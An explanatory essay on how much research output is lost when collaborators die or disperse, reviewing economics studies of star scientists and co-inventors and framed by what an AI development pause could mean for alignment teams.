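# Knowledge held by research teams and the output lost when collaborators disperse

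## What a team can know that no member knows alone

Much of what a research group can do comes from its members' individual training, knowledge of the literature, and skill with instruments or programming languages. The rest depends on those particular people working together, and it may disappear when they part, even if each of them continues doing research. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have tried to measure this loss, often by following researchers whose collaborators died, whose employers failed or whose laboratories moved.

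The subject matters to AI policy because of proposals for a pause, an agreed or imposed halt to the development of more capable frontier AI systems. In a pause, some alignment teams, which work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, might lose their funding or their place in a company. Suppose a team of five broke up as a result, and each member found a research job in a different place. They would all still know everything they had known about machine learning, so what would be lost?

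### General, firm-specific and team-specific capital

Economists use "human capital" for the skills and knowledge that make a person productive, and they sort it by where it is useful. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) draw these distinctions in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, a study of American patent inventors. General human capital, such as the ability to design a sound experiment, raises a person's output with any employer and any colleagues. Firm-specific capital is useful only inside one organisation, though it helps with any colleague there, present or future. In an AI company it would include knowing how to get time on the computing cluster and who must approve an experiment on an unreleased model.

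Team-specific capital raises output only when particular people work together. Two researchers who have written six papers together may have settled, without discussing it, who drafts and who criticizes the draft, and one may have learned that when the other says "probably fine," he has not checked. Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024), in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, describe this capital as common knowledge about communication, coordination and problem-solving that a team cannot easily write down or pass to another group.

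A researcher who transfers to another team in the same company keeps her firm-specific capital but loses access to her team-specific capital. The reverse happens when a rival company hires her together with her closest collaborator (a joint move).

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders have not written down, or cannot. It is easy to confuse with team-specific capital, but a physics case that Collins (2000) followed closely in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* helps distinguish the two.

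For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time once set ringing. Physicists measure this as a quality factor, or Q, and wanted high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The Moscow group reported values of up to 400 million, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere got much above 50 million. In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still could not reproduce the high values. He returned the next summer, and after another week they measured a Q above 100 million. Much of what he knew would have been hard to put in a paper: how much care to take over the clamp, how much grease to leave on the silk thread that held the crystal (he sometimes greased it by running it behind his ear), and how many days to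 keep adjusting the setup before believing a low reading.

A member of the Glasgow team who had been there for the visits then took the know-how to Stanford and repeated the measurement again with no Russian in the room. So one person can hold tacit knowledge and take it elsewhere, though passing it on requires some weeks of side-by-side work at each new place. Breaking up the Moscow group might even have spread it faster. Tacit knowledge can also sometimes be replaced. Collins attributes the delay only partly to its absence, and he mentions an Australian group that reported repeating the result independently, with a tungsten wire instead of silk. The Glasgow leader said of working with the visitor that "you hardly needed to exchange words". That ease could not have been taken to Stanford, because it depended on the two of them being in the same laboratory.

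### Transactive memory

Transactive memory is a group's shared sense of who knows what, which lets members rely on one another's knowledge. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, define it as a shared system for encoding, storing and retrieving information, and compare it to a set of separate computers, each with a directory of what the others hold. In a research group, one member may remember which datasets turned out to be faulty and another why the group gave up on a method two years ago, while the rest remember only whom to ask. This saves effort but leaves each member with gaps, which do no harm until the group breaks up. A newcomer arrives without such a directory, and building one takes time and practice, as Wegner and colleagues note.

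Lewis and Herndon (2011) argue in *Transactive Memory Systems* that transactive memory requires more than knowing who knows what. Members must also know different things, since that knowledge is of little use when everyone knows the same things, and the group needs habits for passing new information to the right person and retrieving it later. These exchanges produce what Lewis and Herndon call integrations, in which members discover links between the things they separately know and arrive at knowledge that none of them had before. For example, one member of an alignment team might notice a model behaving oddly on a certain kind of question, and another might know that a batch of training data from the same months contained an error, but neither fact explains much until someone connects the two.

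Once someone has said the explanation aloud, all five know it and can take it to their new jobs. When they disperse, they lose the next explanation they would have worked out together.

### What goes missing in a break-up

Output can fall for at least three reasons after a team breaks up, and discussions of lost teams often conflate them. The remaining members may lack the absent person's knowledge, they may lack the working relationship, or they may have lost equipment, code and data that stayed with the old employer.

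A group can sometimes replace an expert by hiring another or consulting the old one. It can buy new equipment and get permission to copy code. But it can do little to preserve or replace a working relationship except keep the people together or give new colleagues time to build one. In AI, the loss of equipment could easily outweigh the other losses. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer may lose most of her computing power and the unreleased models she was studying, and her output might collapse even if she had always worked alone. It would be a mistake to count that collapse as lost team-specific capital. Doing so would also lead to the wrong policy, because a pause that left her access in place would prevent the collapse.

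A simple equation for two researchers, A and B, with equipment held constant, separates the person from the relationship:

*Y* = *a* + *b* + *J*(*t*), where *J*(*t*) = *m* + *g* × *t*

Here *Y* is their total yearly output, and *a* and *b* are what each would produce alone. The joint term, *J*, is the extra output they get from working together. It has a fixed part, *m*, for how well they suit each other, and a part that grows by *g* for each of the *t* years they spend together. Suppose each would write three papers a year alone, *m* is zero and *g* is a quarter of a paper. After eight years, the joint term is two papers a year.

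| Situation | A alone | B alone | Joint term | Total papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together for eight years | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| B dies | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B part, both still in research | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A and B reunite | 3 | 3 | up to 2 | up to 8 |

Dispersal is the break-up of a team whose members are alive and may go on working elsewhere. It removes only the joint term, perhaps temporarily, whereas a death also removes a person. After dispersal, A and B can still talk, may keep writing together at a distance, and could later take jobs in the same place. By then their habits would have faded a little and the field would have moved on, so whether they would resume at two papers a year or fewer is an empirical question.

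The lasting loss from a separation depends largely on whether *m* or *g* is larger. If *m*, how well partners suit each other, matters more, a separated researcher needs only to find another good match, which should not take long in a city full of similar researchers. If *g*, the gain from years together, matters more, she starts from zero with every new partner. Jaravel and colleagues call these the "match" and "experience" views, and their evidence favours experience, with gains that rise roughly linearly over time. If gains keep rising this way, a partnership that A begins on the day she loses B will always be eight years younger than the old one would have been, and so always two papers a year behind. That forecast is probably too pessimistic for long careers. The average pair in the inventor data had filed fewer than two patents together, which is weak evidence about decades of close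 work, and some old partnerships would have ended anyway.

A team of five contains ten pairs of collaborators. If one member dies, the team loses four pairs. If all five go to separate places, it loses all ten. Two members who move together keep one pair, and three who move together keep three. If the pairs are about equally valuable, a complete dispersal can destroy more joint output than a death, even though all five members keep their individual skills.

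Studies of deaths also miss part of the loss in the table, because researchers usually track only the survivor's output, which leaves out *b*. The loss they measure is the survivor's share of the joint term, plus the value of any advice the dead colleague would have kept giving. A colleague who moves away can still give advice, so estimates from deaths probably overstate how much dispersal damages a single tie. Consistent with this, Baghai and colleagues found a smaller loss among inventors whose employers went bankrupt than the one reported after co-inventors' deaths, although the two studies do not compare quite the same things.

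### Why collaborative researchers are a poor guide

Comparing people who collaborate a great deal with people who work alone doesn't isolate the effect of collaboration, because productive people attract collaborators. They win the grants that pay for students and postdocs, who then become coauthors, and strangers seek them out. Output and collaboration would rise together even if *J* were zero.

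In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (October 2026), Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues tested whether publishing more leads to having more coauthors or the reverse. They counted the publications and distinct coauthors of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. The two counts are closely linked, and 1% more publications goes with about 1.3% more coauthors. Among researchers with similar numbers of publications, coauthor counts scatter in the regular way that a simple chance model predicts, but publication counts scatter much less regularly among researchers with similar numbers of coauthors.

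Frota and colleagues then generated artificial data under each hypothesis. The real data resembled the artificial data at least as closely as two artificial sets resembled each other in 40% of runs with publications as the driver, but in only 1% of runs with coauthors as the driver. The contrast was sharpest in the physical sciences and engineering, and borderline in biology. The test did not distinguish between the two directions in the other five areas, which included health and the humanities. No single area's result remains significant after correcting for the eight tests, and the results did not favour collaboration as the driver in any area. The earlier work they review is more mixed. For example, a study of economists by Ductor found that coauthorship raises output.

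This is good reason to distrust the raw correlation, but we can learn much less from it about teams. The study counts distinct coauthors, so a partner on forty papers adds one to the total, and so does someone who ran a single assay. Two people who wrote only with each other for their whole careers would appear in the data to have worked almost alone. The joint term is supposed to grow with the depth of the tie, which was never measured. Career totals also don't show what came first, and Frota and colleagues state that they have not estimated what would happen if somebody added or removed a collaborator. They consider studies of sudden collaborator loss considerably more decisive on that question.

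### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

A natural experiment is an event that changes some people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their work and leaves similar people unaffected. A collaborator's unexpected death comes close to this. It ends a collaboration that neither person chose to end, so the survivor's later output reflects the loss rather than whatever might have led the two to drift apart.

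A before-and-after comparison is still not enough, because output also changes with age and the state of the field. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing the affected group's change over time with that of a similar unaffected group. In an invented example, researchers who lose a collaborator go from 4.0 papers a year to 3.6, a fall of 0.4, while similar researchers who lose nobody go from 3.8 to 4.1, a rise of 0.3. If the first group had also risen by 0.3, it would have reached 4.3, so the estimated effect of the loss is 3.6 minus 4.3, or −0.7 papers a year. Looking only at the affected group would have given −0.4, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would have given −0.5.

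Measuring the effect of losing a collaborator requires a suitable comparison group. The whole population of researchers is unsuitable because people with many collaborators are more likely to lose one and are usually more productive to begin with. In Jaravel and colleagues' data, inventors who lost a co-inventor had made an average of 12.4 patent applications and earned about $177,000 a year, compared with 2.3 applications and $144,000 in the full population. So for each inventor who died at 60 or younger, Jaravel and colleagues looked for a living inventor with the same birth year and number of applications, assigned that person an imaginary death in the same year, and used that person's co-inventors as the comparison group. These "placebo" survivors averaged 11.9 applications and also earned about $177,000.

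The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if nothing had happened. No one can observe that directly, but the groups did move in parallel beforehand.

Dispersals are harder than deaths to treat as accidents, since a firm may go bankrupt partly because its inventors were doing badly. Its failure also deprives everyone there of projects and equipment, whether they worked in teams or not. Baghai and colleagues therefore compare inventors who relied heavily on colleagues at the failed firm with inventors who relied on them less. This removes from the estimate much of the damage that the failure did to everyone, but it cannot remove every difference between people who like working in teams and people who do not. Studies of deaths give a cleaner estimate, but a death causes a larger loss than separation alone.

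## Deaths of star scientists

Most later studies of collaborators' deaths, including Jaravel and colleagues' study of inventors, follow the design that Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) introduced in *Superstar Extinction*. That paper traced the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. The coauthors' output fell by about 8% and did not recover. This decline is probably a poor measure of the output lost when a research team breaks up, because most of these coauthors had not published with the star for years, and most of the evidence about why their output fell suggests causes other than lost teamwork.

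### The stars and their coauthors

Azoulay and colleagues started from 10,349 elite life scientists, roughly 5% of the profession, who had each met at least one of seven criteria, such as membership of the National Academy of Sciences or exceptional funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Between 1979 and 2003, 248 of these scientists died at 67 or younger, before winding down their research. Their own colleagues could have anticipated 136 of the deaths, most of them from cancer. The other 112 died suddenly, many of heart attacks and several in plane crashes or diving accidents.

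To find the surviving coauthors, the researchers matched names on the stars' papers against a roster of faculty at American medical schools and found 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor. The sample therefore includes graduate students, postdocs and technicians from the star's laboratory only if they later joined a medical school's faculty. Only about 8% of the coauthors were former trainees. A typical pair was two established scientists, who often ran separate laboratories.

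Most of the coauthors had weak ties to the star. At least half had written only one paper with the star, and the average was just under three. When the star died, the pair's last joint paper was nine years old on average, and only 12% of the coauthors worked at the star's institution.

For 5,064 of the coauthors, Azoulay and colleagues found a similar scientist whose star collaborator had lived. They matched each pair on career stage, publication record, number of papers with the star, time since the last of those papers, and how often other scientists cited the star. They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. They measured output as the number of papers a year, weighting each paper by its journal's impact factor (the average number of citations its articles receive). This gives more credit for papers in prominent journals, but good and weak papers in the same issue count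 equally.

### A slow and lasting fall

After a star scientist died, collaborators' output fell by 8.8% in the estimate without matched controls and by 8.2% with them. When Azoulay and colleagues left out papers written with the star, the fall shrank to between 5% and 6%. Part of the fall therefore came from the loss of joint papers with the star, but the survivors also published less with everyone else. As a check, the researchers gave the control scientists' stars imaginary dates of death and repeated the analysis. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

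The gap widened year after year, became statistically significant only three to four years after the death, and showed no sign of closing in the fifteen years the researchers plotted. If disrupted teamwork were the cause, the gap would probably open at once, as joint projects stalled, and then narrow as the survivors adapted. Grief should also fade. Azoulay and colleagues suggest instead that coauthors needed a few years to use up the star's last insights. They add that NIH grants usually run for three to five years, so a scientist might not feel the star's absence until applying for a new one. The number of grants coauthors won did fall by about 9%, although that estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

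The loss varied widely among the surviving coauthors. Those who had no other elite collaborator lost about 15% of their output, while those who already held the highest honours, such as membership of the National Academy, lost almost nothing. The loss was also smaller for older coauthors, with no detectable loss among those more than 25 years past their final degree. Azoulay and colleagues could count citations to individual papers for coauthors who were themselves in the elite group. These coauthors' output of papers in the most-cited 1% fell by about 15%, compared with 6 to 9% for most other citation categories, so the loss was not limited to minor papers.

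### Testing the explanations

Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing groups of coauthors. If stars mattered because they used their influence at the NIH to help coauthors, for example, then the coauthors of stars with such influence should have lost the most output. The table converts their estimates into percentages. Each figure is the difference between one group's change in output and that of the remaining coauthors, so a minus sign means that the group lost more. The two rows on number of joint papers instead compare each group with coauthors who had written only one or two papers with the star.

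| Group of coauthors | Difference in output change | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 3 to 9 papers with the star | −4% | None |
| Wrote 10 or more papers with the star | −3% | None |
| Published with the star in the last three years | −2% | None |
| Star had recently sat on an NIH review panel | +4% | None |
| Star in the top quarter for network position | −3% | None |
| Former trainee of the star | +6% | None |
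| Worked at the star's institution | +4% | None |
| Top quarter for overlap with the star's topics | −11% | 5% level |
| Shared only middle-author places with the star | +11% | 10% level |
| Star in the top quarter for citations | −8% | 10% level |
| Star in the top quarter for NIH funding | −3% | None |

If coauthors' output fell because teams broke up, those who had written many papers with the star, or had worked with them recently, should have suffered most. Their losses were only slightly larger, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Coauthors with ten or more joint papers published about 6% more papers without the star than they had before the death, which suggests that some found new partners or did more with old ones. That estimate is also imprecise, and the increase did not make up for the joint papers they lost.

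**Funding and networks.** A star might also help coauthors in non-scientific ways, such as steering grants towards them or introducing them to useful people. After a star's death, coauthors of stars with ties to NIH review panels did no worse than others. Neither did former trainees, whom a mentor might be expected to look after. Coauthors of stars who linked many otherwise separate scientists lost more, but the difference was not significant. The review-panel result is weak evidence because only about five of the 112 stars had sat on a panel in the five years before they died. Even if former trainees had done worse, that comparison could not have cleanly separated the loss of a patron from the loss of a source of ideas, since a mentor might be both.

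**Location.** After a star died, coauthors at the star's own institution fared about the same as those elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that working side by side adds little, because a death also frees laboratory space and internal funds, and the institution may have tried to compensate the people most affected. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate mixes these effects.

Azoulay and colleagues measured how much each coauthor's topics overlapped with the star's by comparing the terms that staff at the National Library of Medicine assign to biomedical papers from a list of about 25,000. They took the terms on the coauthor's papers from the five years before the star's death, excluding papers written with the star, and calculated what share also appeared on the star's papers. They illustrate the measure with Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, rivals who shared a Nobel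 Prize in 1977. The two published nothing together in the five years before the prize, but two-thirds of the terms on Guillemin's papers from those years also appeared on Schally's. A high score means that two people work on the same problems, even if they are rivals.

Output fell by about 6.5% among coauthors outside the quarter with the highest overlap. Azoulay and colleagues report that the top quarter lost a further 12.2%, or 10.9% if their estimate is converted in the same way as their main result. The total loss for the top quarter was therefore about 17%.

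Some personal contact also seems to matter. In the life sciences, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory. Those in the middle have often contributed less and may barely know one another. Coauthors who had only appeared alongside the star in the middle of the list had no net loss.

Coauthors of the most-cited stars lost about 11% of their output in total, compared with a statistically insignificant 3% for coauthors of the others. The size of the star's grants made little difference to the loss. We would expect this if the star had supplied ideas more than money.

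### Lost ideas or broken teams

Azoulay and colleagues infer from these results that the coauthors lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. In economists' terms, the coauthors lost a knowledge spillover, a gain in one researcher's output from another's ideas. Azoulay and colleagues picture each star at the centre of an "invisible college," a scattered group of scientists who work on the same questions and follow each other's results. When the star dies, fewer new ideas reach the group. This would explain why coauthors who had not written with the star for a decade still lost output, why coauthors' papers with other people suffered, and why the effect was permanent.

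The argument is reasonable, but Azoulay and colleagues call the case circumstantial. Only one of the table's eleven comparisons reaches the 5% significance level, and only just. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach that level about 43% of the time. When the researchers divided topic overlap into four groups instead of two, they could not establish that the groups differed. The citation and topic-overlap results fit the same account, which makes it more believable than either result would alone, but neither is strong.

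Coauthors' output may also have fallen because they lost the help of a star who was a journal editor or had influence with editors. Azoulay and colleagues could not test for that. They also could not measure what happened to people who had never written with the star, so the coauthors' loss may not be a loss to science, particularly if outsiders enter the field after the death. They predicted that the deaths of less distinguished scientists would have smaller effects, though Jaravel and colleagues later found substantial losses after the deaths of ordinary inventors.

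The 136 deaths that colleagues could have anticipated are harder to fit into the account. The 6,515 coauthors of these scientists lost only about 4% of their output in the estimate with controls, and the number of papers they wrote with other people did not fall. If a star's ideas were irreplaceable, a year's notice should not have helped so much. Coauthors may have used the time to find other partners and sources of ideas. Alternatively, their output may have begun to fall while the star was ill, in which case comparing the years before and after the death misses part of the loss. The yearly estimates suggest an early decline, but it is tiny and statistically insignificant. If the notice did help, these deaths may be a better guide to dispersal than the sudden ones, because people can often anticipate the end of a grant or the closure of a laboratory.

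### Stars who helped their colleagues

A scientist's ideas help colleagues only if the scientist shares them. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) measured scientists' helpfulness separately from their productivity by counting how often they were thanked in the acknowledgments of 50,541 articles in the *Journal of Immunology*. He classed scientists as highly helpful if they had ever been in the top 20% for thanks received in a year, and as highly productive if they had ever been in the top 5% for both citations and impact-weighted publications.

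Oettl studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, along with matched immunologists who did not. Of those who died, 35 were both productive and helpful, 28 were helpful but not especially productive, 17 were productive but not especially helpful, and 69 were neither. He measured their coauthors' output in impact-weighted papers, excluding papers written with the person who died.

After productive and helpful scientists died, their coauthors' average output still rose, but by much less than that of the coauthors of matched living scientists. Both groups of coauthors had averaged 8.26 impact-weighted papers a year before the deaths. Afterwards, the bereaved coauthors averaged 11.25 and the others 13.94.

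After adjusting for career stage and other differences, Oettl found that the death of a productive and helpful scientist reduced coauthors' quality-weighted output by 16% relative to the death of a scientist who was neither. The death of a helpful scientist of average productivity reduced it by 14%. The deaths of productive but less helpful scientists had no distinguishable effect. The number of papers did not fall in any of these comparisons, so the losses came from lower quality.

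Losing a scientist whom others had thanked for criticism and advice also did more damage than losing one thanked for materials, tests or technical work. Oettl suggests that conceptual help is hard to replace and that its benefits do not last. This makes sense, since a lab can keep using a cell line after the colleague who supplied it dies, but each new draft needs a critical reader.

These results strengthen the case that coauthors lose ideas and advice, but the evidence has limits. The conclusion that unhelpful stars do not matter rests on only seventeen people. Researchers may also thank powerful colleagues out of politeness or caution, so an acknowledgment is not proof of help. Oettl often could not tell from an obituary whether the death had been sudden, though he excluded scientists with very long careers and found no decline in output before the deaths.

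If advice accounts for much of the loss, dispersal should do less damage than these deaths, because a colleague who changes jobs can still read drafts. She may read them less often after she moves away, but most of the coauthors in these studies did not work near the scientist who died.

### Whether the survivors keep working together

Both studies follow individual survivors, so neither can detect whether a group has held together. Samila, Oettl and Hasan (2021) come closer in *Helpful Behavior and the Durability of Collaborative Ties*. They examined 11,084 pairs of immunologists who shared a co-author. Some of these co-authors died, and the others were close matches who lived. The researchers checked whether each pair continued to publish together.

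If the colleague who died had been unhelpful, again judged by acknowledgments, the remaining pair's chance of collaborating again fell by 5 to 12 percentage points relative to the matched pairs. This is a large drop, since pairs in the data published together in only about 14% of years. Pairs who had lost a helpful colleague continued to collaborate much as before. Samila and colleagues argue that an unhelpful colleague may hold a group together only by actively arranging projects and settling disputes, while a helpful one teaches the others to help each other. They found some evidence that people who had worked with helpful colleagues became more helpful.

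Oettl's earlier result was that losing a helpful colleague lowers the quality of each survivor's work, so it is surprising that these survivors are also more likely to stay together. One death can remove a valuable source of advice but leave the remaining relationships intact, while another can weaken those relationships without removing such a source. Measuring only the survivors' publications would not reveal this difference. When a whole team disperses, however, good habits learned from a helpful colleague may not be enough, because the remaining members are also separated from each other.

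### Coauthors with similar and different expertise

A star scientist's ideas should matter most to coauthors who work on similar problems. But a star with very different expertise may be harder to replace, because the surviving coauthor cannot do the star's part of the work alone. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, looked for both effects among the coauthors of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. Their data contain 9,263 star-coauthor pairs.

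Si and Wang measured intellectual distance through the journals in which each person published. Two journals are close if their articles cite other journals in similar proportions, and two scientists are close if their papers tend to appear in close journals. Like Azoulay and colleagues, they left out each pair's joint papers, which would otherwise make any two collaborators look close. They then divided the coauthors into the closest 40%, the middle 45% and the most distant 15%.

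After the star's death, the closest coauthors published 11.1% fewer papers relative to the middle group, and the most distant published 13.5% fewer. The middle group showed no significant change. The closest coauthors' publications weighted by journal impact fell by 18.3% relative to the middle group, and their papers in the top 15% for citations fell by 10.6%. The most distant coauthors had no significant loss on either measure of quality.

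Si and Wang conclude that close coauthors had relied on the star for ideas and shared know-how, while distant ones had relied on the star for skills they lacked. The result for close coauthors agrees with the topic-overlap result in *Superstar Extinction*. The loss among distant coauthors is a new finding, and the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the estimate suggests. A formal test of whether losses were larger at both extremes than in the middle was not significant (p = 0.16). Si and Wang also chose the group boundaries after seeing the data, although other boundaries gave similar results. When they tracked the distant group on its own, they found no clear fall ten years after the death, so its loss appears only in comparison with the middle group. With three alternative measures of distance, the fall in the number of papers among distant coauthors persisted, but the losses among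 close coauthors mostly disappeared. Si and Wang attribute this to the cruder measures putting people in the wrong groups.

The loss among distant coauthors resembles a loss of transactive memory, since these pairs knew different things, but a scientist could lose output this way without ever having developed a shared memory with the star. If a biologist depends on one statistician who dies, the work stops because no one is left to do the statistics. If the statistician moves to another city instead, the biologist can still send her the data.

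### How much of the loss was joint knowledge

The typical pair in *Superstar Extinction* had written one paper together, years before the star died. The joint term in the equation for two researchers must have been close to zero by then, since the two had no current project and probably few shared habits left to lose. The 8% fall in output among such coauthors is good evidence that a star's ideas and advice are valuable to others, but it is poor evidence about team-specific capital because most of these pairs had stopped working as a team.

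The study also does not show that team-specific capital is small, because it could easily have missed a substantial amount in close partnerships. Only about 5% of the coauthors, or about 260 people, had written ten or more papers with the star, and the estimate for them is very uncertain. It is compatible with a loss anywhere from about 11% smaller to about 15% larger than that of casual coauthors.

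The star's own laboratory would have been a better place to look for the loss of shared knowledge. Its students, postdocs and technicians worked with the star and each other every day, and they would have known who had tried which method and whose results needed checking. Few of them appear in the faculty roster, and Si and Wang likewise excluded anyone who had published only with the star, to remove students. That choice helps separate the influence of colleagues from that of mentors, but also removes much of the group whose shared knowledge was most at risk.

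## Deaths of ordinary co-inventors

Few of the inventors whose deaths Jaravel and colleagues studied were stars, and half had applied for no more than one patent. Yet their co-inventors lost about as much output as coauthors did when an eminent scientist died. The closest collaborators lost the most, as we would expect if the deaths destroyed team-specific capital. Two later studies complicate that reading. One, from Germany, found no loss among survivors who had the same employer as the dead inventor. The other suggests that survivors mainly lose a younger colleague's up-to-date knowledge.

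### A slow fall in patents and pay

Jaravel and colleagues linked patents to the tax records of more than 750,000 inventors living in the United States between 1996 and 2012. Of these inventors, 4,924 died at 60 or younger, and the researchers matched 4,714 of them to living inventors. They counted anyone who shared at least one patent with an inventor as a co-inventor. The 4,714 inventors who died had 14,150 co-inventors, and their living matches had 13,350, who served as the placebo group.

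Eight years after the death, the survivors earned about $7,000, or 4%, a year less than they otherwise would have. That is about half of what an extra year of schooling usually adds to earnings. Their patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was down 15%. Over the period of up to nine years after the death, they averaged about 9% fewer patents. Patents in the most-cited 5% fell by only about 2%, so the survivors mostly lost ordinary inventions.

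Much of the fall came from the loss of patents that the two inventors would have filed together. When Jaravel and colleagues left out every patent that named the dead inventor, the fall was about 3%. Separating joint patents from the others in this way is fairly reliable because American law requires a patent to name all its inventors, and a court can invalidate one that does not.

The tax records do not give causes of death, and some survivors must have seen the death coming. As a check, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2017) excluded inventors who had ever claimed a tax deduction for high medical costs (*Online Appendix to “Team-Specific Capital and Innovation”*). The estimated loss of earnings grew by about a tenth, and the loss of patents rose from 9% to 12%. Illness before the death had probably hidden part of the effect.

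The survivors' losses grew slowly, as they did for the coauthors of stars. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to invent something. A survivor may become less productive as soon as the co-inventor dies, but the patents and pay of the next year or two come largely from work the pair had already done. If so, the loss should build up more gradually in fields where invention is slow. To test this, they ranked fields by how long it usually takes for a later patent to cite an earlier one. In the slower half, the further drop in patents after the fifth year was 38% larger. This weakens the argument, made in the study of star scientists, that a slow decline points to lost ideas, because the breakup of a team can also cause a slow decline.

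### Ruling out the firm and the wider network

An inventor's death might hurt co-inventors by disrupting their shared firm, or by cutting off ideas that travelled through a wider circle of acquaintances. Jaravel and colleagues therefore followed two more groups, each with its own placebo group. The first consisted of 13,828 inventors who worked at the same firm as the dead inventor but had never patented with them. The researchers chose firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where one death should matter more. The second consisted of 11,264 co-inventors of co-inventors who had never patented with the dead inventor, never worked for the same employer and never lived in the same area.

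| Group | Change in patents | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| All co-inventors | −9% | 1% level |
| All co-inventors, leaving out patents that named the dead inventor | −3% | 5% level |
| Coworkers who had never patented with the dead inventor | +3% | 10% level |
| Co-inventors of co-inventors | 0% | None |
| Co-inventors with a different employer | −7% | 5% level |
| Pairs with one member at a university and one at a company | −10% | 5% level |
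| Co-inventors of inventors in the top 2% for citations | −15% | 1% level |

The coworkers' earnings did not fall, and their patents rose slightly, perhaps because the death freed up a promotion or a budget. These results are hard to reconcile with a general disruption of the firm. For co-inventors of co-inventors, the estimates rule out a loss more than half the size of the direct co-inventors' loss. People who had cited the dead inventor's patents but had no closer connection showed no significant loss either. An "invisible college" like the one proposed in the study of star scientists would have included these people.

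Firm-specific capital does not explain the results well, because the loss persisted when the two inventors worked for different employers. Employers were identified by tax number, and one company can have several, so some of these pairs may have shared an employer. Pairs with one inventor at a university and the other at a company avoid this problem, and the survivors in those pairs lost about as much as other survivors.

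Jaravel and colleagues also compared surviving collaborators of the same inventor, to check whether the inventor had been irreplaceable to all of them, however well they worked together. Those who had worked more closely with the inventor lost more, so the loss depended on the relationship as well as the person.

### Closer pairs lost more

On average, survivors had shared 55% of their patents with the inventor who died. This share was the best predictor of the loss. A survivor whose share was one standard deviation (38 percentage points) above average lost about 14% of patents, compared with 9% for the average survivor. The loss was also larger when more years separated the pair's first and last joint patents, and smaller when the last one was long past. The number of joint patents made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the share and the timing.

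The loss also depended on seniority. Jaravel and colleagues divided inventors into four groups by earnings three years before the death. Survivors lost income when the dead inventor had been in their own group or a higher one, but showed no significant loss when the dead inventor had been in a lower one. This fits poorly with the idea that the capital belongs to the pair, since the survivor should then lose income whichever partner dies. Junior inventors may gain more from senior ones than they give back, but that cannot fully explain the results, because inventors also lost income when someone in their own group died.

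In some teams of three, one inventor had patented separately with each of the other two before they all worked together. The loss was 15% to 30% larger when that person died than when one of the others did, perhaps because the other two had trusted each other mainly through the person who introduced them. The loss was also about 15% larger in teams whose members differed more in age, pay and citations (again by one standard deviation), and about 10% larger where the survivors had shared more of their patents with one another. In such groups, each survivor's other partners have also just lost a colleague. A full break-up might therefore cause a larger loss than the sum of the losses for each pair, although the study included no such break-up.

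### Match against experience

Jaravel and colleagues counted the inventors in the survivor's narrow technical field who worked for the same employer in the same area. Survivors with more such people nearby found new co-inventors faster, but their patents and earnings fell by just as much as those of other survivors. If a partnership's value came mainly from a good match, and not from experience together, survivors who could soon find a similar partner should have recovered.

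The result favours experience, but the comparison depends on a minority of survivors who had many similar colleagues. For at least three quarters of the survivors the count was one, which presumably means that they were alone in their field at that employer. Another version covered everyone within commuting distance, where the typical survivor's field had five inventors. It gave much the same answer and is more convincing.

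The survivors as a whole did not gain significantly more new co-inventors than the placebo group. Some of the lasting loss may therefore come from survivors never replacing their partner, and that part of the loss would be little evidence of how long a replacement takes to become as good as the original.

Jaravel and colleagues tested the role of experience directly by asking whether the end of an older partnership led to a larger loss of patents. They measured the time between the first joint patent application and the death, which they call the length of potential collaboration. They did not use the time over which a pair had kept patenting, because partners who suit each other will keep going for longer. Each extra year added about 2.5 percentage points to the loss of patents, so four more years roughly doubled the average loss. They found no sign that the gains from experience level off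 with time. The results were similar among partners who had met in mid-career at large employers, where differences in how well people matched should be smaller.

Each year of partnership added about a third less for a survivor who was ten years older at the first joint patent. Jaravel and colleagues take this as a sign that people invest less in a working relationship when they have less time to benefit from it. If the gains came only from learning by doing, age at the start should not matter.

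Counting years this way is a problem because at least half the pairs had filed all their joint patents within a single year. For a pair with one joint patent, ten years of potential collaboration means one patent ten years ago and none since. Jaravel and colleagues argue that including such idle years makes their estimate too low. But their own test of closeness found that the loss is smaller the longer ago the last joint patent was filed. When the first joint patent is also the last, the two findings conflict, possibly because the tests control for different things. Still, the evidence that collaborators accumulate know-how together is less direct than the phrase "years of collaboration" suggests.

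### Pairs of two, six and ten years' standing

A rough calculation of what the experience estimate implies can start from the average pair, which had filed its first joint patent about 6.9 years before the death. The assumptions are that the average loss of 9% applies to a pair with exactly that much experience, that the loss grows by the same amount with each additional year, and that the pairs are otherwise alike. A further assumption is that each survivor would have filed 20 patents over the following years if the partner had lived.

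| Years since first joint patent | Estimated change in patents | Difference from the expected 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3% | 0.6 more |
| 6 | −7% | 1.3 fewer |
| 10 | −15% | 3.1 fewer |

The gain in the first row is implausible, since an inventor is unlikely to benefit from losing a recent partner. It arises because a straight line through the average reaches zero at just over three years. A more sensible reading is that new partnerships have little accumulated value, so the fixed part of the joint term, *m*, is close to zero. Each additional four years adds nine points to the loss, so the loss roughly doubles from seven years to eleven but grows by a smaller proportion after that.

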